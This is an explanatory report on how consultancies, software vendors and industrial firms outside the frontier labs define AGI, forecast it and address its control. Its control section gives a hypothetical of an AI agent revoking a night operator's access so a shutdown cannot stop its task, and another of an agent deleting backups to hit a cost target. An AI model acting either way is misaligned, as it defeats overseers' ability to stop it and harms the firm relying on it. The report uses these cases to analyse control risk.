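# How companies outside the frontier AI labs describe AGI and its risks

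## What AGI means, which firms are covered, and two meanings of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, unlike AI that does a single job such as playing chess. No definition is generally accepted. The companies best known for pursuing AGI are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. Many other businesses publish their own explanations of AGI, including consultancies, software vendors, chip suppliers, analyst firms and industrial manufacturers. Customers, standards committees and governments read these explanations.

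One criticism of these explanations is that they define AGI by a list of abilities and leave out control, meaning who could stop or correct such a system, and how. Whether the criticism is fair depends on what "AGI" and "control" mean, and people use both terms in several ways.

### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 article about military technology, though his description also covered industry. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes his description of systems that rival the human brain and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without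 knowing of Gubrud's article. Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book, whose definition of AGI includes "autonomous self-control", meaning the system's control of itself rather than anyone's control of the system.

AGI began as a term in technical papers, and its meaning has since shifted, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also used a cruder definition, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reject that sort of test because the iPhone also earns billions and is not considered generally intelligent.

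These differences can change the answer to whether AGI exists. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tests it against five families of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological test profiles and efficiency at learning new skills. The result under economic definitions was undetermined, for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored the claim alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the result is an illustration more than a measurement. It is still a good reason to ask what a company means by AGI before judging whether its claims about AGI are right.

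Many definitions of AGI are capability checklists, or lists of abilities a system must have to qualify. A short checklist might require perception, language, planning and learning new tasks. A system would pass if it could read a warehouse floor plan, discuss it, plan a delivery route and learn a new site's rules in a day. The checklist does not cover whether the warehouse manager could stop the deliveries.

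### Firms outside the frontier labs

A firm counts as outside the frontier labs if its main business is something other than training the most capable general models. McKinsey and Bain are consulting firms. Amazon's cloud division AWS, Databricks, IBM and Salesforce sell computing services and software, Nvidia and Arm design chips, and Gartner rates technologies for buyers. Mecalux makes warehouse systems, and Siemens factory equipment.

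Amazon is hard to classify as a company outside the frontier labs. Besides its cloud business, it has had a unit called Amazon Artificial General Intelligence, whose Amazon recruiting page mentions "frontier models" but never defines the term. In 2026 the company closed the AGI Lab it had founded two years earlier and put its AGI work under Peter DeSantis, alongside its chip and quantum teams, according to The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab*. Resources now go to a group for Frontier Model Research, according to reports in The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*. On 1 December 2026 that group released Ergo, a model with downloadable weights that Amazon (2026) described as "frontier". On Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4%, against 85.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 80.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Amazon therefore does train large general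 models, though it is some way behind the leaders. AWS's writing for cloud customers still belongs with the outsiders' texts because it serves the same purpose.

Nvidia is a borderline case for a different reason: it profits from the race to AGI by selling chips to the labs. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with another 400,000 to come. Nvidia also trains models but is not among the leading developers, and its Nemotron 3 Ultra scored only 4.1% on the Amazon test.

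### Engineering control and loss of control

Engineering control means comparing a system's output with the expected output and correcting the difference, including by handing control to a person. For example, a robot arm places gearboxes on a production line. Sensors measure the gripper's position, a controller calculates its distance from the target, and the motors move to reduce that distance. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the arm halts and an operator takes over. The operator also has a stop button that cuts power to the motors. The button can have ordinary engineering problems, such as a corroded contact, a slow brake or a bad position on the wall. But the arm's program has no model of the button and no way to prepare for it, so if the button works in Monday's test, it will work on Tuesday, wear aside. The formal definition of control from the international standards bodies ISO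 and IEC belongs to this engineering tradition.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect an AI system, possibly because it works against their attempts. This could happen if the arm were replaced with an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions through software or machines with limited human direction. Suppose a company tells the agent to move all its records to a new database by morning. The agent ranks its possible plans by their chance of finishing the job, and it has information that a night operator can stop it.

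Let *p* be the chance that the operator stops the work, and let *c* be the chance that trying to bypass the operator, say by revoking their access, ruins the job. If nothing else can go wrong, a plan that leaves the operator alone succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and a plan that bypasses the operator succeeds with probability 1 − *c*. The second plan ranks higher whenever *c* is smaller than *p*.

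An agent can do this without malice or consciousness, since it only has to predict outcomes and rank them. A faster and more reliable stop button may even make the problem worse, because it raises *p*, unless it is also harder to circumvent. The example is simplified, since real agents don't necessarily make this calculation, and designers can train or program them not to interfere with the operator. But the example shows why passing a stop test is weaker evidence about the agent's later behaviour than about the arm's, because the agent's behaviour can depend on what it predicts about the button.

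The phrase "loss of control" also has older uses, which makes company documents harder to interpret. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked at how other industries use it. For cars it can mean a skid away from the driver's intended path, and for aircraft a departure from the intended flightpath. In the nuclear industry it covers both runaway chain reactions and missing radioactive material. Definitions also differ within AI. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, a statement of research priorities, limits the term to cases with "no clear path to regaining control", while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery. A US bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers both the arm and the agent, because its definition includes a system that merely behaves contrary to its programming as well as one that "subverts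 oversight or shutdown mechanisms".

Stix and colleagues grade loss-of-control events by how severe they are and how hard it is to interrupt the harm. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain; a "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain; a "strict" one is permanent, with human extinction as the example. They also argue that a malfunction could cause a loss of control even if researchers solved the problem of giving AI the right goals, so the risk isn't limited to agents that resist. Some of their advice would be familiar to industrial engineers, such as giving a system the fewest permissions it needs for its task. An industrial firm that describes good engineering control has therefore said something relevant to loss of control, though it hasn't addressed a system that plans around the controls.

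### Does a definition of AGI have to mention control?

A definition can cover what a system can do and leave its governance to another document, which is a good reply to the charge that checklists omit control. The definition of a lorry, for example, contains no speed limit. AI researchers deliberately separate capability from governance in this way.

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wanted to define levels of AGI like the standard levels of driving automation. They compared nine earlier definitions and settled on two dimensions, performance and generality. Their scale for general systems runs from "Emerging" (roughly the standard of an unskilled person) through "Competent" (at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks), "Expert" (the 90th percentile) and "Exceptional" (the 99th) to "Superhuman". In 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging". One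 of their principles is to judge a system by its potential, whether or not it has been deployed, because requiring deployment would make the rating depend partly on legal, social and safety hurdles.

The same paper discusses control later, in a separate table of six levels of autonomy. The levels run from a person doing everything to a fully autonomous agent, where the example risks are misalignment (AI not acting as people intend) and concentration of power. According to the paper, greater capability makes more autonomy possible but doesn't determine how much to grant, so a company could build an AGI and use it only as a tool. Capability and autonomy aren't completely separate, though, because the paper's proposed tests for AGI would include knowing when to ask a person for help, which it describes as necessary for alignment.

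Hendrycks and colleagues draw the line more sharply. They define AGI as AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they turn this into a score. Ten abilities count for 10% each:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
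- speed

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on about a century of test data. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored 57%, with both scoring zero on long-term memory storage. The score doesn't depend on who can stop the system, and in principle a system could either stop whenever anyone asked or resist, whether it scored 50% or 100%. The paper has a separate entry for "self-sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and "defend its existence", and which might arrive before or after AGI.

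This does not imply indifference to control. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review backed by experts from more than 30 countries. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a separate section on loss of control. IBM and Deloitte were among the industry reviewers, so the subject is familiar to some firms outside the labs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also has a separate heading for assessing the risk of loss of control. At Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues' framework of March 2026 divides general intelligence into ten faculties. It places a system's "propensities", including how well it aligns with human values, "beyond the scope of this paper", but calls them critical for decisions about deployment.

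Companies that train models split their disclosures across documents in the same way. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission refers readers to a separate Frontier Model Safety Framework for the capability thresholds at which safeguards apply. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

But the reply works less well when a definition itself triggers consequences. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever defines AGI determines when a company can announce that it has arrived, and valuations, regulation and contracts may depend on that timing. The reply also assumes that the other document exists. A lab has its safety framework, but a maker of warehouse equipment may have published only one web article on AGI. A fair test therefore has to consider the whole text. Leaving control out of the definition matters only if the firm also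 leaves it out of the risks it names and the advice it gives.

### Four questions, and how much the answers are worth

That test consists of four questions about each document: what counts as AGI, when the firm expects it, which risks the firm names, and who keeps control and how.

A forecast date for AGI means little without a definition. If two firms both expect AGI in 2030, but one uses OpenAI's economic test and the other uses Hendrycks and colleagues' score, they are forecasting different events. Similarly, a long list of risks can cover bias, job losses and data leaks without mentioning a system that people can't stop.

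The question about control needs the most care. "Human oversight" means arrangements that let a person monitor an AI system, step in or overrule it, but the phrase is easy to write. An answer is more useful if it identifies the person and the mechanism, and more useful still if the mechanism would work on a system that predicted its use. Sometimes "control" has a commercial meaning unrelated to safety. In the Ergo announcement, Amazon says customers think open weights "put them in control of their AI", meaning they can run the model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data.

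All these texts are fairly weak evidence of what companies think, and many are marketing. When Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, the trade publication TechSpot ran the headline *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. A commercial interest doesn't make a claim false, but Aguilera Briones draws a comparison with a safety standard that is suspect as a public standard, however good its technical content, because the firm it regulates wrote it.

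A firm's web page also may not reflect what its engineers believe. They may never have seen it, and the people who design the emergency stops may follow strict rules on AI that the company doesn't publish. If a firm doesn't mention control, that is decent evidence of what it tells its customers but much weaker evidence of what it does.

The nine cases, from McKinsey's 2020 primer to the EU's 2026 exemption for machinery, are also not a representative sample. Each has something on the public record about AGI or the control of AI, while many companies have published nothing. The share of these cases that mention control therefore can't be used to estimate the share across industry.

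## McKinsey's 2020 primer on AGI for executives

The earliest of the nine cases is an eight-page article from McKinsey's operations practice, published in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. In *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence*, Berruti, Nel and Whiteman (2020) addressed managers who had seen alarming headlines about AI and wondered whether to act on them. They wrote that AGI is probably decades away but worth preparing for now.

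They define AGI as AI "as capable of learning intellectual tasks as humans are", and list seven capabilities it would need. For each one they describe what machines couldn't yet do:

- Sensory perception: a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could fool a self-driving car, although the sign was still obviously red. Computers also struggled to judge depth from a still photograph, or to tell from the sound of a phone call that the caller was near traffic.
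- Fine motor skills: anyone can get keys out of a pocket, but few people would let a robot hand do it for them. A robot hand had recently learned to solve a Rubik's cube, which showed how much work even one dexterous task took.
- Natural language understanding: writers leave out whatever they expect readers to know, and machines lacked that common sense. Translation software lost the context from one sentence to the next.
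- Problem solving: a home robot should notice a blown light bulb, then replace it or call someone. No system had the common sense for this, or could simulate what might happen in situations of every kind.
- Navigation: satellite positioning and automatic mapping worked well, but robots couldn't reliably plan movements through imagined spaces without human preparation.
- Creativity: machines could draw and compose music, but they couldn't understand and improve their own code.
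- Social and emotional engagement: call-centre software could detect an angry voice, but empathy was "a distant prospect".

This evidence consists of examples, with no error rates or test scores. Most of it comes from Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In July 2018, his *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* described seven things AI could hardly do. They match McKinsey's seven one by one, including the examples of the taped sign, the keys and the light bulb. McKinsey's "creativity" corresponds to Brooks's "Write or Debug a Computer Program". Berruti and colleagues credit Brooks with other ideas but not this list.

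The primer also changed the list's purpose. Brooks wrote that he had picked seven things to give a sense of the range, and that plenty of others were equally hard. The primer turned the seven into a checklist of capabilities that "true AGI will need to master".

Brooks had in mind a robot that could look after an elderly person at home, which explains why so much of the list is physical. The list fits McKinsey's own definition badly, because a system that could learn any intellectual task but had no hands would meet the definition and fail the checklist. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities include no motor skills, and a fifth of the score is for long-term memory, which McKinsey's list omits. The same system could therefore be close to AGI on one checklist and far from it on the other.

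### Four tests based on children

Berruti and colleagues also borrow four "simple ways to measure our progress" from Brooks, this time crediting him. They are the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Two of these had already appeared in about 2005 in Spinney's article *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, which gave a six-year-old's dexterity and a toddler's object recognition as Brooks's career goals.

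*Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, the next part of Brooks's 2018 essay, gives the fullest account of what children can do at each age. A two-year-old can see that a rock can be used as a chair, and can learn what a giraffe is from a single drawing. A four-year-old can follow a conversation for many minutes and tell which remarks are meant for them. A six-year-old can tie shoelaces, use chopsticks and safely pick up a cat.

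For the eight-year-old, Brooks describes an experiment called the false-belief task. A child and another person see a toy elephant in box A. The other person leaves, and the experimenter moves the elephant to box B while the child watches. A child who understands that people can hold false beliefs will predict that the other person will come back and look in box A.

Brooks wanted well-informed people to judge a system's general competence after spending a long time with both the system and children of the right age. He didn't intend any of these goals as tests, because he thought that people had gamed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and that competitions encourage narrow tricks. Relying on such judgments makes the goals hard to game but also a poor measure for an executive, because two informed observers could disagree and have no procedure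 for settling it.

The eight-year-old's ability to work out what people believe and intend also matters for control, because an AI agent with that ability could better predict whether an operator would stop it. Neither Brooks nor McKinsey makes this connection, and McKinsey's primer presents the ability only as a milestone toward AGI.

### Dates in answer to dangers

The primer opens with warnings from prominent people that AGI would put civilisation "under serious threat". Berruti and colleagues contrast these with the views of researchers who think AGI is decades away or won't arrive this century. They cite Brooks's date of 2300 and report that the leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis thought AGI was nowhere close. They also quote Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, as saying that AGI is "not a 'thing'". For a shorter timeline, they quote Richard Sutton, a computer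 scientist at the University of Alberta, who in 2017 gave human-level AI a 25% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance of never happening.

The date of 2300 deserves less weight than its prominence suggests. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks explains that he was one of 18 people Martin Ford surveyed for a book. He had answered 2200, called himself an outlier, and later wished he had said 2300. The average answer was about 2099, or about 2093 without his. Berruti and colleagues were right that Brooks was "far from being a lone voice" in expecting a long wait, but almost no one else expected one of nearly three centuries. Brooks wrote in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* that he is usually an outlier in such surveys.

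Sutton's 25% odds matter more for a business. Berruti and colleagues make a good argument that even a small chance of AGI within a decade justifies paying attention. But 25% is not small, and most companies would plan seriously for a change that likely if they expected it to transform society.

If AGI would threaten civilisation, a fifty-year delay also gives people more time to prepare but leaves the threat unexamined. Brooks argues that if AGI is a long way off, the world will have changed so much by the time it arrives that nobody can say anything sensible about its threats today. That's a respectable reason to set the question aside, though it gets weaker the sooner AGI is likely to come, and McKinsey's primer doesn't include it.

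The possibility of AI improving itself comes up twice. A sidebar on the history of AI mentions it when explaining "superintelligence", a name that some people give to AGI systems that could rapidly design even more capable ones. The main text discusses it only under "creativity". The worry is that a system clever enough to rewrite its own code would become better at rewriting it, and so on until it far exceeded any person. Berruti and colleagues present this as a technical hurdle, since the system would first have to understand the vast amount of code that people had "cobbled together". Brooks had made the same point while mocking the fear that such a system would then "kill us all". The primer keeps the hurdle and leaves out the fear. It gives one reason for calm, that machines couldn't yet do this, and no account of what would restrain them once they could. (Bain begins *What is Artificial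 General Intelligence (AGI)?* with an AI that teaches itself and surpasses people.)

Berruti and colleagues say very little about who keeps control of AGI. They advise executives to "begin to consider the right governance, conditions, and boundaries for success", without naming a person or a mechanism. They recommend "human in the loop" technology, but they mean tools that make staff more productive. The closest they come to proposing a control is a remote human pilot for a home robot, which they suggest only until the robot can manage alone. They use "existential risks", which in writing about AGI usually means risks to humanity's survival, to mean risks that "your business might face".

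McKinsey's primer omits control from its definition of AGI, its risks and its advice, so the general criticism of capability checklists applies to it. A fair defence is that its readers ran factories and call centres, had no influence over AGI research, and in 2020 weren't buying systems that could plan around an operator.

### What the seven actions would lead a firm to buy

The primer ends with seven recommendations. The right-hand column below translates each into the sort of thing a company would end up paying for.

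| Recommendation | What a firm would buy or build |
|---|---|
| Follow AGI developments closely | A scouting team, contacts with start-ups, a scorecard for tracking progress |
| Prepare the workplace for narrow AI | Simpler processes, rearranged floor space, sensors, digital records |
| Invest in "human in the loop" tools | Analytics for managers, software that assists call-centre staff |
| Spread technical skills beyond the IT department | Platforms that need little or no coding, with training and rules for their use |
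| Organise workers more flexibly | A reorganisation that lets staff move between projects, and probably software to match them to work |
| Place small bets | Stakes in ambitious AI companies in the firm's own industry |
| Try open innovation | Joint projects and shared platforms with universities, governments and other companies |

Nearly all of this advice would be useful even if AGI never arrived, so it is a sensible hedge for a firm that can't judge when AGI will arrive. It is also close to what a consultancy would recommend anyway. Berruti and colleagues write that the "digital and automation programs of today" can smooth the transition to AGI, and McKinsey advises companies on such programmes.

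Nothing in the table would help a firm limit or stop an AI system. An insurer that followed the advice in full would by now have digital claims records and easy automation tools in every department. An AI agent could use both to read claims and trigger payments. The insurer would then need limits on the agent's permissions, a log of its actions and someone with the authority to cut it off. Berruti and colleagues write that spreading technology beyond IT "does not mean letting technology run wild", but they say only that the governance there should "encourage rather than stifle innovation".

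### The 2024 explainer

In March 2024, after ChatGPT had made AI a concern for company boards, McKinsey published *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, which reuses much of the primer. It lists eight capabilities instead of seven because McKinsey split perception into seeing and hearing. It repeats the examples of the taped stop sign, the light bulb and the robot hand with the Rubik's cube, and adds that the hand kept working while someone prodded it with a stuffed giraffe.

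McKinsey's estimate of when AGI will arrive became firmer between 2020 and 2024. The 2020 primer quoted a range of views, including Sutton's estimate of a one-in-four chance by 2030. The 2024 explainer left Sutton out, kept Brooks's date of 2300, and told executives that AGI was "still decades away, at the very least". The summary under its title gave "decades, if not centuries". This shift was odd after four years of fast progress, and the explainer gave no new evidence for it beyond the claim that chatbots were "essentially prediction machines".

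McKinsey also replaced the four tests based on children with the Turing test, which the primer had recommended abandoning. According to the explainer, no AI tool had yet passed it.

McKinsey also removed the warnings about civilisation. It replaced the primer's "commenters fearing superintelligence" with "sci-fi fantasies", but kept the point about AI rewriting its own code. Of the seven actions, it kept four: staying informed, human-in-the-loop tools, flexible organisation and small bets. It replaced the other three with investing in AI now, building a foundation of data and talent, and considering "ethical and security implications". That last item is the only real addition on risk, and it covers cybersecurity, data privacy and biased algorithms. A firm that followed it might buy better data protection and an audit for bias, but it still wouldn't have a plan for a system that people couldn't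 stop.

McKinsey's website still carried the explainer with "decades away, at the very least" in June 2026, and *An executive primer on artificial general intelligence* was still online in its original wording in September 2026. McKinsey may have left them unchanged more from neglect than conviction, since companies rarely revise old web pages. But an executive who looked up AGI on the site in the summer of 2026 would have found the 2024 estimate stated in the present tense.

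### The checklist at the end of 2026

Language is the clearest change since 2020, when software lost the thread between one sentence and the next. Chatbots now follow long documents and conversations. Even Brooks, who is no enthusiast, wrote that the performance of ChatGPT and its rivals went "way past the old comparisons" of the Turing test. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, objects that language models produce text that sounds like an answer but may be invented, and that they have no lasting memory beyond the text in front of them. These are real faults, but they are different from the problem software had in 2020.

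Much of problem solving has gone the same way. By December 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence took for granted that language models could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, but noted that the models couldn't write down the answer with a pencil.

The most important change is in AI's ability to work with code, because the primer's only reason for calm about self-improvement depended on AI being poor at it. In 2018 Brooks said that AI that could read, debug and write programs was "not even in the same galaxy" as existing systems. To show why, he took a short routine that reverses a list, replaced all its informative names with single letters, and sent it to two experienced colleagues. One ran experiments but could only guess that it walked down a list. The other suspected a reversal and confirmed it by simulating the code in his head and on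 paper. Brooks reasoned that if any AI could understand the routine, every programmer would already have that AI.

Programmers now have such tools. Brooks accepts that coding assistants have made "real progress", though he calls the field narrow, and the best models' scores on Amazon's software engineering test also suggest progress. This doesn't prove that AI will improve itself without limit. A modern model's abilities lie mostly in billions of learned numbers rather than in code that people wrote, so improving it usually means training it again, which takes experiments and a lot of computing power. But the hurdle McKinsey described is largely gone, and its texts describe no other.

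Social and emotional engagement is harder to score because McKinsey's heading covers both whether people want to interact with a machine and whether the machine understands people. Making people want to interact was never very difficult. Brooks describes Kismet, a robot head that his student Cynthia Breazeal built in the 1990s. It understood no English and spoke nonsense syllables, yet a volunteer held a fairly coherent conversation with it and showed it his watch. Understanding people is harder, and Brooks doesn't expect a robot that understands human existence as a six-year-old does before 2050.

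Perception and navigation have improved unevenly. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* reports that Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, ran in five major US cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Its cars still rely on remote staff for advice. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent so many requests for human confirmation that replies fell behind and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo responded with an update to let the cars act "more decisively". McKinsey's advice didn't cover this kind of human in the loop, in which people help control the machines. A practical weakness of the arrangement is that enough people have to be available when many cars need help at once. Progress is slower indoors. As of mid-2026, Brooks knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get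 around an ordinary home with its clutter and steps.

Dexterity is the largest remaining gap, though it has narrowed faster than some experts expected. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges for robots, from opening a door with a round knob to using a key, and expected them to take years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months. Holson had assumed that handling keys would need a hand with many fingers and that spreading peanut butter would need a sense of force, but the company's robots used only cameras and pincers. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints a comment in which he admitted he was wrong.

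However, these robots had extra training for the tasks, and a camera can't help a robot find keys inside a pocket, as in McKinsey's example. Human-like hands are a separate problem. They are for now good only for "research and demos", according to a passage from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum quoted by Lee (2026) in *How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that present training methods won't solve this. He has a stake in the argument because he runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots and has public predictions to defend, but he has also built and sold robots for decades.

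McKinsey's primer was too optimistic about robots and missed the technology that closed the language gap. Berruti and colleagues thought a simple robot that helped elderly people at home was plausible within ten years. With just over three years left, Brooks knows of no reliable demonstration of a robot helping someone wash, use the toilet or get out of bed. Berruti and colleagues looked to new algorithms, quantum computing, 5G networks and data from robots for the next leap, and never mentioned the transformer, the 2017 design on which large language models are built. Brooks admits he didn't foresee language models either.

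If AGI requires all seven capabilities, one can still conclude that it has not arrived, mainly because AI falls short on manual dexterity and household tasks. But AI is much closer than it was in 2020 to meeting McKinsey's one-line definition, which is about learning intellectual tasks. That definition matters more for decisions about control, since an agent can revoke an operator's access to a database without any physical skills.

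### Did executives share the calm?

A survey from June 2023, between the two McKinsey texts, suggests that executives were divided over whether AI could destroy humanity. Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld asked chief executives about this at his Yale CEO Summit. Fortune (2023) reports that 119 took part, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. Of the 119, 8% said it could happen in as little as five years, 34% said within ten, and 58% said it could never happen and that they were "not worried".

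Sonnenfeld called the results "pretty dark and alarming", and Egan's headline, *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, combined the two worried groups. Even for a random sample of 119 people, the margin of error on 42% would be about nine percentage points either way, and this sample wasn't random. Attendance was by invitation, and *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023) gives the event's theme as the reality behind AI's "Vague Threats, Hopes, and Hype", so the guests may have been thinking about AI more than other executives were.

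The question is a bigger problem than the sample. Someone who put the chance of destroying humanity at 1% could honestly agree that the "potential" exists. The reported answers also include nothing between ten years and never, so a chief executive who expected the danger in 2050 had no good answer to choose. Neither did anyone who accepted the view in McKinsey's primer that AGI was decades away but would matter enormously.

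Even with those limits, the survey suggests that business leaders did not all share McKinsey's tone. About 50 of them thought AI could destroy humanity sooner than McKinsey expected AGI to exist. The other 69 were more confident than McKinsey, which never ruled out the danger. Egan reports "little consensus" among the respondents on AI's risks and opportunities generally. Nine months later, McKinsey published its explainer for the same kind of reader and removed the warnings about civilisation.

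## How AWS, Databricks, Bain and Mecalux explain AGI to customers

McKinsey's 2024 explainer is one of many company web pages that answer the question "What is AGI?" for people who search for it online. Four others that were online in 2026 come from firms that sell different things. AWS's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* promotes Amazon's cloud services. Databricks, which published *What is Artificial General Intelligence?*, makes software that companies use to store and analyse their data. Bain is a consultancy, like McKinsey. *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2026) comes from Interlake Mecalux, the US branch of the warehouse equipment maker Mecalux, and is the only one of the four with a date, 16 July 2026.

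| | AWS | Databricks | Bain | Interlake Mecalux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as AGI? | Software with human-like intelligence that teaches itself, with "autonomous self-control" and some self-understanding | A system that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks and pick up new ones without retraining | AI that can learn any intellectual task and carry knowledge from one field to another | AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, through continuous learning, versatility, abstract reasoning, multimodal understanding and autonomous planning |
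| When? | No date; "a distant goal" | No date; "a distant goal" that may never arrive | In daily use by 2030; a 50% likelihood of full AGI between 2040 and 2061 | No date; "a long-term objective" |
| Which risks? | None | Misaligned goals, existential risk, economic and social disruption | Existential risk and control, job losses, unclear responsibility, military use, plus bias and privacy | Dependence and cyberattacks, ethics and bias, job losses, concentration of power |
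| Who keeps control, and how? | No answer | No person or mechanism; a summary of debates about governance | People must be able to restrain AGI or switch it off, but this may not work | Staff who validate decisions and handle exceptions; governance committees |

### Needing a person as a limitation

These definitions mention control mostly as something AGI would take over from people. AWS's definition includes "autonomous self-control", Ben Goertzel's old phrase for a system that directs itself, and AWS adds that AGI would solve problems "without manual intervention". Databricks lists dependence on "human oversight" and curated datasets among the limits of today's AI, and "autonomous goal formation" among the abilities that current systems lack. Interlake Mecalux expects AGI to learn without human intervention and set its own goals.

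AWS, Databricks and Mecalux combine capability and autonomy in their definitions of AGI, which makes those definitions harder to defend than the one from Morris and colleagues, who rate the two separately. A manager who learned the term from these companies would reasonably expect AGI to need fewer supervisors, and might take an approval step as a sign that the product isn't finished.

People also lose one chance to step in if a system chooses its own goals. When a company tells an agent to move its records to a new database, the company has picked the goal, so only the method can surprise it. If the system picks the goal too, someone has to notice that the goal is wrong before they can correct it.

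### How close the risks come to loss of control

Of the four companies, Bain comes closest to describing the problem of an AI agent that plans around attempts to shut it down. In a few sentences under the heading "Existential risk and control", it warns that an AGI whose goals conflict with human interests "even subtly" could cause irreversible outcomes. It says people must be able to "restrain or deactivate" such a system, but concedes that restrictions may not work against a sufficiently intelligent model.

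Bain's advice doesn't follow up on the warning. The company recommends AI literacy, internal governance frameworks and "independent oversight" to check that systems follow ethical guidelines, without specifying who could shut a system down. It lists automating "executive-level strategy development" and managing financial portfolios among the benefits, but gives clients who take the warning seriously no way to decide which of these jobs are safe to hand over.

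Databricks also points out that an AGI with misaligned objectives could do substantial harm "even if operating as designed". Engineering control can miss this kind of harm. Suppose an agent is told to cut a company's storage bill by 20%, and it deletes every backup that nobody has opened for a year. The bill falls by 20%, so comparing the result with the target shows no error, and the company doesn't discover the problem until it needs one of the deleted backups.

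Databricks also covers existential risk. It cites theorists at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, and contrasts their views with those of experts who find such scenarios speculative. Of the four companies, only Databricks uses the phrase "loss of control", in a passage on science fiction that credits cautionary stories with helping to legitimise alignment research. It then reports that there is no consensus on governance. The discussion is a fair summary for a student, but it contains no practical steps for a company about to deploy agents.

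Interlake Mecalux puts its concerns into four groups:

- technological dependence and sophisticated cyberthreats
- ethical, regulatory and bias problems, including privacy and legal accountability
- job losses and changes to the workforce
- concentration of technological power in a handful of companies

Dependence is the closest of these to loss of control, and in discussing it Mecalux says companies must maintain "effective oversight of increasingly autonomous processes". Mecalux doesn't explain the connection, but a warehouse example makes it clear. Suppose one system decides where every pallet goes, and the planners who used to do this have left. The manager can still stop the system, but then no lorry gets loaded. In practice the system will be left running through faults that would once have halted it, and people will have lost some control without the system doing anything to prevent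 a shutdown.

Concentration of power is a worry about which people are in control, since a few technology companies could dominate critical infrastructure and still be able to switch their systems off. Legal accountability mostly matters after harm has occurred. Job losses are even less related to whether people can control AI, except that they can make people more dependent on it.

Mecalux also seems to contradict itself on oversight. It says autonomous planning would reduce "the need for constant human oversight in certain operations", then advises companies to maintain human oversight because people will remain essential for "validating decisions, managing exceptions". The two statements are compatible if a supervisor handles exceptions and nobody watches every pallet. Oversight then depends heavily on how the supervisor learns of exceptions, which Mecalux doesn't address. If the AGI itself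 decides what counts as an exception, the supervisor sees only what the AGI reports, whereas a separate scale that flags a pallet at twice its expected weight gives the supervisor an independent check.

Its other advice is more practical than anything the other three companies offer on control. It suggests training non-technical staff to recognise when a decision needs human judgment, and running pilot projects before a full launch. A pilot should catch ordinary faults, but, like a stop test, it is weaker evidence about a system that can tell a pilot from real operations.

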